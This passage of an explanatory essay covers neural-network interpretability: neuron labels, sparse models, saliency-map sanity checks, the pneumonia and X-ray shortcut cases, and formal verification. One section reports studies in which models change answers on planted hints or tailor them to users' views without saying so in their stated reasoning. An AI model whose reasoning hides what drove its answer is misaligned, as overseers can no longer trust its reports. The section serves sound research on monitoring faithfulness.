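In November, Goodfire followed with a more technical case, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), based on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Like Kimi K3, this model uses only some of its parameters at each step. Its neurons are in groups called experts, and a router sends each piece of text to a few of them. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 activations in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2 percent to zero. The model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by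 2.9 percent. The weak activations that make neurons look untidy therefore matter fairly little to the output. This supports Cammarata's choice to concentrate on strong ones, although by Bushnaq's comparison with computing power, a small rise in loss can undo a lot of training.

Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's activations into "modes" according to which other parts of the model caused and used those activations. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

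AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in several ways. In one test, a judge model used a description to distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text, with 95 percent accuracy. This test is fairly easy because a description can be too broad and still pass. If a neuron fires only for Colorado, the description "places in the American West" would probably be enough to separate passages about Colorado from random ones, yet it would wrongly predict that the neuron fires for Utah.

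A harder test was to switch a neuron off and replace its strong activations with ones that a model had guessed from the description. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that the method could repair. The agents also used the descriptions to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words and parts of words). This is better evidence than the 95 percent, because a description that merely fitted past examples would be unlikely to lead to stronger activations than any in the collection.

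*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a separate study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, for John the Ripper and John the evangelist, although it looks polysemantic if only its inputs are considered. An automatic description of when the neuron fires didn't mention John.

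Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts *at once* in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Unlike Cammarata's 2 to 4 percent, this figure concerns single occasions, so a neuron that has one effect on one occasion and an unrelated effect on another could go uncounted. A reader may also learn little from a correct label. For example, the John neuron's label, "adds John", doesn't specify which John the model is representing, or whether the model distinguishes between Johns at that point.

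They also checked how models store facts. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but these neurons generally represented related concepts. A fact can therefore be spread across many neurons that people can still partly interpret.

All these results depend on the texts that researchers use. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026) argues that people want to understand networks mainly because networks do unexpected things in unfamiliar situations. The user calls for tests on gibberish, malicious prompts and made-up patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, and proposes a simple standard that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would. The label "Colorado" for a neuron that fires on a text about Colorado doesn't obviously meet this standard.

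### More neurons in larger models

Tigges and colleagues measured weak activations in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test allowed loss to rise by the same 2.9 percent and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token.

In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number of neurons needed for each token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. The share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent to 21.5 percent, but the largest model has 36 times as many neurons in total. The number needed also rose with model size in the other families of dense models, which compute all their neurons for every token.

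| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

A person reading one neuron's label per second would need about four hours to get through a single token in the smallest Gemma 3 model, and more than three days in the largest. A hundred-token answer from the largest model would take about 11 months. That is much less than the 3,300 years of multiplication for one token from Kimi, but nobody could keep the labels in mind or see how they fit together.

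inneratom-ai also found that the Qwen model Goodfire tested looks less sparse on a fuller count. Tigges and colleagues had left one expert untouched, which the model uses for every token. With its neurons included, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, instead of 7.8 percent. Ranking all the neurons together brings the share needed down to 12 percent.

The router may also account for some of the neurons' apparent selectivity. If it sends only medical text to an expert, that expert's neurons will seem to specialise in medicine. In two other models of this type, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It hasn't repeated this check on the model Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

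inneratom-ai counted neurons but didn't label them, so none of this refutes Cammarata's 90 percent figure. A model could need 286,000 neurons for each token, and every one of those neurons could still have a clear label.

### Reading the parts and comprehending the whole

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which created AlgZoo's tiny networks, responded to Cammarata that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models. His figure and Cammarata's 90 percent can both be roughly right, because Cammarata estimates how many parts have a recognisable job, while Hilton means how much of the model's inner workings people can explain.

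The hallway light from the previous section shows the difference. Its first neuron gives the number of switches that are up, and its second is active only when both are, so these labels are complete and correct. The network subtracts the second activation twice from the first, which turns the light on when exactly one switch is up. If it subtracted the second activation only once, both labels would still be correct, but the light would be on when *at least* one switch was up. Someone with perfect labels for every neuron therefore couldn't say what the network does without also knowing how the neurons combine. With two neurons, they can look up how many times the second activation is subtracted. In a large model, each neuron's contribution mixes with those of many thousands of others, and these interactions make networks hard to understand.

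Neel Nanda thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). In an earlier interview with Robert Wiblin, he had called networks "only kind of a black box", because "we know exactly what is happening on a mathematical level" but don't know what it means. He compared the research to biology, which can achieve a great deal without fully understanding an organism. In the MIT Technology Review coverage, Nanda calls Cammarata's work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier.

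Potts's criticism applies more to the essay than to the work that followed. Tigges and colleagues tested descriptions that predict things about neurons, which a hunch wouldn't do. Cammarata acknowledges that the news is not a full solution and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

Neurons are also only part of a language model. Attention layers, which sit between the layers of neurons, move information from one place in the text to another. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, thinks neurons are already fairly tractable but expects researchers to need different tools for attention and for the residual stream. Even a full set of neuron labels would not explain how the word "refund" at the start of a conversation affected an answer at the end.

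Readable parts can still be useful to someone who doesn't need to understand the whole network. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by their labels and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped the researchers study how models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. Similarly, an engineer at Moonshot might find the neurons in Kimi related to refunds and see which of them were active when it made a promise it shouldn't have. The engineer would learn more from this than from a list of 104 billion multiplications, but wouldn't learn what Kimi will promise in an untested conversation.

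### Networks trained to be readable

Developers can also try to build networks that are easier to read from the start. In 2022 Anthropic changed the activation function in a language model's neurons. *Softmax Linear Units* reports that the share of neurons for which a person could quickly form a clear hypothesis about what the neuron represents rose from 35 to 60 percent, with no loss of performance. However, the change may have made other features even harder to find.

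In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few enough connections for a person to follow. To find out how a model did a particular task, they removed as many parts as they could without spoiling its performance. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar loss.

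One task was to close quoted text in computer code with the same mark that opened it, single or double. In the circuit for this, one neuron detects a quotation mark and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. A later attention step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model produces the matching mark. The model could still do the task when the researchers removed everything else, but failed when they removed these parts. For this small task, at least, people understand both the neurons and the connections between them.

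Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and to run as an ordinary model of the same ability. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers struggled to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro has at least 28,000 times that many parameters.

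A company is unlikely to pay a hundred times as much for a chatbot just because its engineers can understand how it works. Gao and colleagues therefore also tried training a sparse model to match the internal activations of an ordinary one, so that people could study the sparse model and apply what they learned to the original. The results are preliminary, and the approach has the same problem as sparse autoencoders, since people would again be studying a copy of the model rather than the model itself.

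## Whether explanations are true to the model

Nobody can read a large network from end to end, so people usually rely on post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training, to learn why it gave some output. Samek and colleagues offer such explanations as the remedy for black boxes. But an explanation helps only if it is faithful, meaning that it identifies what actually produced the output. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode, but the explanation cites a low income. The bank's auditors might approve a model they should reject, its developers would fix the wrong thing, economists would learn something false about who repays, and the applicant would contest the wrong reason. The explanation might still convince all of them, because a low income is a sensible reason to refuse a loan.

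### Two kinds of heatmap

Samek and colleagues present two methods for making heatmaps. Sensitivity analysis scores each input by the size of the output's slope in that input:

Rᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

A pixel gets a high score if a small change to it would change the output a lot. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output instead and passes it back through the network, layer by layer, until every input has a share. The shares add up to the output:

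R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ = f(x)

In the simplest version, each neuron k divides its relevance Rₖ among the neurons of the layer before, in proportion to what each of them contributed to k's total. Neuron j therefore receives

Rⱼ = Σₖ [ xⱼwⱼₖ / (Σᵢ xᵢwᵢₖ + ε) ] · Rₖ

where xⱼ is its activation, wⱼₖ is the weight from j to k, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

When the inputs to the hallway-light network are 0.3 and 0.1, only the first neuron is active and the output is 0.4. The slope is 1 for both inputs, so sensitivity analysis scores them equally. Relevance propagation gives 0.3 to x₁ and 0.1 to x₂, the amount each added to the sum. With one switch fully up and the other down, the light is on and the raised switch gets all the relevance, although flipping the other would turn the light off. The propagation rule multiplies by the input, so an input of zero never gets any relevance.

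The rooster photograph shows the same difference. Yellow flowers hide part of the bird, and Samek and colleagues explain that sensitivity analysis would mark the flowers, because changing those pixels to reveal more of the bird would raise the network's "rooster" score. Relevance propagation marks the red comb and wattle, where the score came from. Both heatmaps can be correct, but someone who read the sensitivity map as a record of the network's evidence would wrongly conclude that the network recognises roosters by the flowers in front of them.

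To compare the two methods, Samek and colleagues replaced 9-by-9-pixel patches of each picture with random values, starting with those the heatmap ranked highest, and recorded how fast the network's score fell. On average over 5,040 images, the score fell faster with relevance propagation. This method also did better when they deleted words from 4,154 text documents.

Replacing the pixels a heatmap marks with noise and measuring how far the model's score falls is a proper test, because a heatmap that marked the wrong pixels could fail it. However, the test favours relevance propagation. The sensitivity map was right to mark the flowers in front of the rooster, but the test can't confirm this because covering the flowers with noise doesn't reveal the rooster. A picture with patches of noise is also unlike anything in the training data, so some of the fall in the score may come from the unfamiliar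 noise instead of from lost evidence.

### Heatmaps that ignore the network

If a heatmap describes a network, it should change when the network does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. They also trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

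Plain slopes changed a great deal, as they should, and so did the maps from Grad-CAM, which takes slopes at a late layer of the network. But guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it computes slopes backward through the network, gave almost the same maps for a random network as for a trained one. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any model or training. They look convincing because people expect the evidence for a bird to lie along its outline.

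Another method multiplies each slope by its input. The bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had become random, because the input is the picture itself and its shapes show through. But the signs of the scores, which separate evidence for a label from evidence against it, lost all connection with the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were random. Someone judging the maps by eye could easily have missed this change.

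Relevance propagation has related problems. Adebayo and colleagues note that its simplest rule is the same as slope times input for relu networks whose neurons have no added constant. Samek and colleagues present a variant that handles positive and negative contributions separately. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found in *When Explanations Lie* that, with its usual settings, this variant largely ignores a network's later layers, which distinguish one label from another. For one photograph, the maps explaining "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical.

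The cause is repeated averaging. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 70 percent of its relevance to its counterpart in the previous layer and 30 percent to the other neuron there. Starting from "cat", the relevance is (1, 0), then (0.7, 0.3), then (0.58, 0.42). Starting from "dog", it is (0, 1), then (0.3, 0.7), then (0.42, 0.58). After ten layers, the shares are 0.50005 and 0.49995 for "cat" and the reverse for "dog", so the two maps look the same. Sixt and colleagues proved that relevance converges like this under fairly general conditions when a rule passes back only positive shares, and they measured the effect in real networks. The simplest rule avoids it by letting positive and negative contributions offset each other.

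One reasonable defence of these methods is that the result of a randomisation test depends on the task, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports. If a photograph contains only a bird, almost any map will highlight the bird. When the researchers built pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave a visibly different map for a random network. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that such maps show the information a network used, not how much each input mattered. This may justify the maps, but only by changing what they mean, and a doctor who reads the highlighted areas of a scan as the most important ones would still be misled.

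### Random networks as a baseline

Newer methods have the same problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature from texts that activated it, then used the description to predict which words in other texts would activate the feature.

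For the largest model, the scores of the random copies overlapped with those of the trained original. Scores were near chance in a control where each word received fresh random numbers every time it appeared, so the test did not produce high scores for everything. For the smallest models, the trained version scored higher than the random copies.

A random network can have readable features because text has structure before a network processes it. If the word "refund" always enters the network as the same numbers, it will produce similar activity each time, and an autoencoder can find a "refund" feature. The label is correct, but it describes the text rather than anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random copies tended to respond to one or a few words. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests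 they represent something more abstract, but the standard scores did not capture this difference.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised part of the autoencoder instead of the network. Training normally sets both when each feature is active and what it adds to the reconstructed activations. They held one of these at or near random values and trained the rest.

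| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the network's activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Readability of the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting given concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

They also made artificial activations out of 3,200 known features, so they could check which features the autoencoders found. Three of the four autoencoder designs reproduced 71 percent of the variation in these activations but found only 7 to 9 percent of the features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth design found 43 percent. Nobody has a list of the true features for a real network, so researchers could easily mistake good reconstruction for evidence that they had found them.

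*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis reported brain regions that responded to the emotions in the pictures, because it checked a great many spots without allowing for how many it had checked. The paper recommends treating explanations of networks as statistical estimates, with a similar safeguard. Researchers would run their method on the real network and on B randomised ones, then calculate

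p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 100 randomised networks, p can be as low as 1/101, or about 0.01. The researchers tried this on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict some property from a network's activations. Probes on the language model BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance at every layer, but they were not significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. In another trial, on where places are in the world, probes on the last layers of a trained Pythia model clearly beat those on randomised versions. The baseline can therefore confirm a finding as well as reject one. But beating a random network shows only that an explanation reflects *something* the network learned.

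### When a model explains itself

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike a heatmap, this text comes from the model itself, and the model uses it as input when it produces the answer. Anyone can read the text, but it can leave out the factor that decided the answer.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' stated reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave a model a multiple-choice question, then the same question with a hint, such as what looked like a leaked answer key. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in these tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. When the researchers trained models in a way that increased their use of hints, the reasoning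 mentioned this use in under 2 percent of cases.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. The kind of hint mattered more. The rate was 79.4 percent when the hint was an answer described as obtained by unauthorised access, but only 35.5 percent when the model was told it had given the same answer before.

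These percentages depend partly on how they are measured. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's experiment, nearly twice Anthropic's figure, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit or the criterion was looser. Classifying the same 10,276 cases a second way gave an overall rate of 82.6 percent instead of 69.7. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also couldn't reproduce Anthropic's DeepSeek figures, according to *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*. The rate came close to Anthropic's original number when Claude 3 Opus judged the transcripts instead of the much newer Claude Opus 4.8.

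Redwood's experiment covered thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6. Anthropic had reported that newer models no longer followed hints often enough for the test to work, but all thirty still followed them. Every model acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap is an artefact, because a model given a right hint may solve the question on its second try without using the hint. Leaving out questions that the models sometimes solved without help reduced the gap to 19 points. The GPT-5.6 models rarely mentioned the hints they followed, but the newest closed models display only a summary of their reasoning, which may have left out some mentions.

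People who see only the final answer learn even less. Using a rough keyword count, Young found that hints were mentioned in 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary questions, without artificially planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports each with a different argument. For example, it might answer yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter.

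Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, came closer to how people now use AI agents, which fetch emails and files. One of their scenarios concerns a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The model could learn the user's politics from the user's message or from a document returned by a tool. The text either summarised the user's views or left the model to infer them from raw material such as emails or browsing history. The researchers counted how often, when an answer matched the user's views, the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to them.

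All 15 models recorded tailoring their answers to information less often when it came through a tool or had to be inferred than when it was in the user's message. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Instructing the models to state the source of every relevant fact, and how it shaped the answer, did not reliably help. The instruction narrowed the gaps in unrecorded tailoring in seven models, but in four of those mainly by making unrecorded tailoring more common when the information was in the user's message.

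Gema and colleagues also tested whether another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, could detect the tailoring. It scored the tailored answer higher than an untailored one about 71 to 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Giving it the reasoning as well as the answer raised this rate by only one or two percentage points when the information was in the user's message, and made no measurable difference when the information came through a tool.

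Incomplete reasoning can still be useful to someone watching for trouble, as Young notes in describing work by Baker and colleagues. A supervisor has good grounds to step in if a model writes that it is going to cheat on a task, but learns much less if the reasoning contains nothing suspicious.

### Models that need no separate explanation

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, concluded that where a decision can seriously harm someone, people should use inherently interpretable models instead of post-hoc explanations. An inherently interpretable model is simple enough to read directly and serves as its own explanation, so the explanation is faithful. A post-hoc explanation that matched a black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, so a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model in 90 percent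 of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 percent, and the person affected doesn't know whether their case is one of them.

An explanation can agree with a model's predictions and still be wrong about how the model makes them. American courts use a commercial score called COMPAS to predict whether defendants will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and concluded that the score depended on race. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so a model can predict COMPAS scores partly from race even if COMPAS never uses it.

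The usual defence of black boxes is that they are more accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary, especially for data in tables with meaningful columns such as age or income. Her best-known example is a list of three rules, found by an algorithm, that predicts an arrest within two years if a person is

- male and aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or
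- of any age with more than three.

The list was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida, but COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. Clerks type these in, and if each entry had a 1 percent chance of being wrong, about 73 percent of the forms would contain at least one mistake.

COMPAS is a weaker example than it seems, because it is opaque only through secrecy. Rudin grants that experts designed it by hand and that it would probably be readable if the company published it. Matching it therefore doesn't show that three rules can match a deep network. Rudin's work on failures in New York's electricity grid is a better example. On a fixed data set, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent. Because her team could read their models, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting these improved the predictions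 significantly.

Rudin suggests that the law could forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder rule would require companies to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This seems worth having even for people who doubt her argument, since it would replace a general dispute about the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability with figures for each case.

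Rudin's argument is much harder to apply to images and language. A rule list needs meaningful inputs, and a single pixel value in a photograph means almost nothing. If the rooster moves slightly to the left, a large share of the pixel values change. Nobody has a short list of rules that recognises roosters from pixels, or one that can answer a shop's customers as well as a trained chatbot. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, and that interpretability is harder to define there. She proposes building some interpretability into the model, for instance by having it compare a new picture with known cases. That helps, but a network is usually still needed to determine which pictures are alike.

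The sparse language models that OpenAI trained are a step in this direction, though a very expensive one. Young describes a cheaper partial solution by Lyu and colleagues, in which a language model translates a question into program code and a computer runs the code to get the answer. People can read the code that produced the answer, but they can't see why the model wrote it. The method works only for questions that can be put into symbols. So a bank that decides on loans from a table of incomes and debts should have to justify using a black box, while a company that wants a chatbot has no comparable alternative to one.

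### Explanations that can fail a test

People who use a black box can at least insist on explanations that predict what will happen when the input or the model changes. A heatmap that highlights the rooster's comb implies that covering the comb will lower the score more than covering an equal area of sky. If a bank tells an applicant that debt was the reason for a refusal, the bank can test this by running the application again with a smaller debt. Reasoning that never mentions a hint implies that the answer would be the same without it, but the hint experiments found that models' answers changed when the hint was removed.

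Some changes to a network can't distinguish between competing explanations of how it works. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network whose input is 0 or 1. Two neurons, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A researcher who switches off B finds that the output still matches the input, and may conclude that A alone produces it. Another researcher switches off A and concludes the same about B. Both explanations pass their tests, and they are equally simple, so researchers can't choose between them by preferring the simpler one.

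Forcing one neuron on at a time shows which explanation is correct. With the input at 0, the researchers set A to 1 and the output becomes 1, which could not happen if only B mattered. Setting B to 1 has the same effect, which rules out the explanation that only A matters. Only the explanation that includes both neurons predicts every result.

In a network of two neurons, it is easy to see which experiment to run. A large network may have backup routes that operate only in certain situations, and finding the changes that would expose them is still an open problem. An explanation may therefore pass every test tried so far even though a different explanation would have passed them too.

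## What test scores leave unchecked

Developers can check a model without an explanation of how it works. They set some of their data aside before training, run the finished model on it and count how often the answer is right. If a bank's model is right for 940 of 1,000 past borrowers who weren't in its training data, the bank has good evidence that the model will be right for about 94 percent of similar borrowers.

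A test score shows how well a network handles images similar to those in the test, but not which features it relies on. Suppose one network recognises roosters by their combs and another by the farmyard behind them. If every rooster in the test photographs stands in a farmyard, both networks can get the same score, and the difference shows only when they are tested on a rooster somewhere else, such as a beach. Samek and colleagues conclude that people should know what a model relies on before they trust it. They call explainable models a prerequisite for guaranteeing that a self-driving car relies on the right features.

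A test score is an average over the cases in the test, and a model can earn it with any pattern that accompanies the right answer in those cases. An image classifier might recognize cows by the grass around them, for example. The score can't show what happens when that pattern fails, as it would for a cow on a beach. It doesn't clearly follow that people have to understand the model, since they could also collect more photographs of cows on beaches.

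### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a large project compared machine learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project and compares models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

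Neural networks were the most accurate. On one data set they reached 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model that converts its weighted sum into a probability. On another they led by only about 0.02. The project still chose logistic regression for use on patients.

The reason came from a less accurate method that produced readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a *lower* risk of dying than the general population. This was true of the patients in the records because hospitals usually put those with asthma straight into intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than others. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

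Suppose that 5 percent of asthmatic patients die in intensive care and that 20 percent would die at home. All the asthmatic patients in the records went to intensive care, so a model learns that their risk is 5 percent, and a test on more such records confirms it. If a hospital then uses the model to send asthmatic patients home, 20 percent of them die. A model that learned this low risk would even score higher on the test than one that didn't, because its predictions would match the records more closely.

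Whether the model is wrong depends on how it is used. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, which the model predicts correctly. A hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know how many would die *without* that care. In a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana says the pneumonia model is good for insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

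The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the inputs. They rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else might need correcting. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment, and a network might then have recommended sending them home. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single weight that the researchers could find and change.

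Samek and colleagues use this case to show why verification matters, but they change some details. According to them, a model learned that "asthmatic patients with heart problems" were much less likely to die of pneumonia than healthy people. The original rule was about asthma alone and didn't compare patients with healthy people. The original researchers found it in the readable rules and only inferred that the networks had learned it too.

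For the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable additive model with 46 inputs, plus ten terms for pairs of inputs, on the records of 14,199 patients, about 11 percent of whom had died. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the best of the unreadable models. It learned the asthma pattern again, and it also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as safer, perhaps because they too received earlier and more aggressive care. The abstract of another talk, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, mentions the same pattern for heart disease. According to the abstract, the 1990s network had probably learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease too, but nobody knew because the rule-based method had produced no rules about them.

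This case supports the verification argument less directly than it seems to, because people found the fault by reading a different model trained on the same data and didn't need to understand the network. But that model's readable rules revealed only one fault, and several others went unnoticed for about twenty years, so the rules were a poor guide to what else the network had learned.

Once someone suspects that a black-box model handles asthma wrongly, they can test it by taking the records of real patients, changing asthma from "no" to "yes", and seeing whether the predicted risk falls. The readable models were useful because they gave people a reason to suspect the problem. Even then, someone had to know enough medicine to find it strange that a rule linked asthma to lower risk.

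### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) measured a similar fault in deep networks for reading chest X-rays. They collected 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and hospitals in Indiana. They trained a network of about seven million parameters on images from NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from those two places, but 0.815 on the Indiana images.

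In the training data, 34.2 percent of the images from Mount Sinai showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1.2 percent of those from NIH. As a result, about 91 percent of all the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and 80 percent of the others came from NIH. Suppose a program ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. For a random pair of one image with pneumonia and one without, the hospital alone gives the correct ranking about 73 percent of the time. In another 25 percent of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, so the program has to guess and is right half the time. Its total score is about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this kind of ranking.

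The researchers then trained another network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9 percent of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, which looked different at each hospital. But the network could identify the hospital without the token. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 percent certainty.

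A network can recognise the hospital, but this doesn't prove that the pneumonia network did. To test whether it did, the researchers changed how common pneumonia was at each training hospital while keeping the overall rate at 5 percent.

| Pneumonia rate in training (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
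| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network scored at the training hospitals and the worse it did in Indiana. A developer who saw only the middle column would have picked the network that did worst in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is much too big to be due to chance.

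Early work on COVID-19 ran a similar risk. Most published studies took their non-COVID X-rays from a collection of children aged one to five, according to *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*. A network could have scored well on such data by telling small children from adults.

Zech and colleagues discovered the problem by testing the network somewhere else, which requires no understanding of how it works. They recommend testing at many hospitals, but even that would miss some faults. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show one. A network that relies on the tube might do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who have no tube and most need the diagnosis.

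### Proving a property of a network

However many tests people run, they check only the cases they try. With formal verification, they can prove something about every case within stated limits. The usual property is local robustness, which means that no small change to a particular input changes the answer. For an input p and a distance ε, the property is:

if |xᵢ − pᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, the network gives x the same answer as p

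If p is a photograph with pixel values between 0 and 1, an ε of 1/255 lets each pixel become one shade lighter or darker. A solver takes the network's weights, the property and a time limit, then proves that the property holds, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time.

The hallway-light network is small enough to verify by hand. Its output is f = relu(t) − 2·relu(t − 1), where t is the sum of the two inputs. The light is on when f is at least ½. With both inputs at 0.5, f is 1. Suppose someone wants to prove that the light stays on if each input moves by up to 0.2, which means t can range from 0.6 to 1.4.

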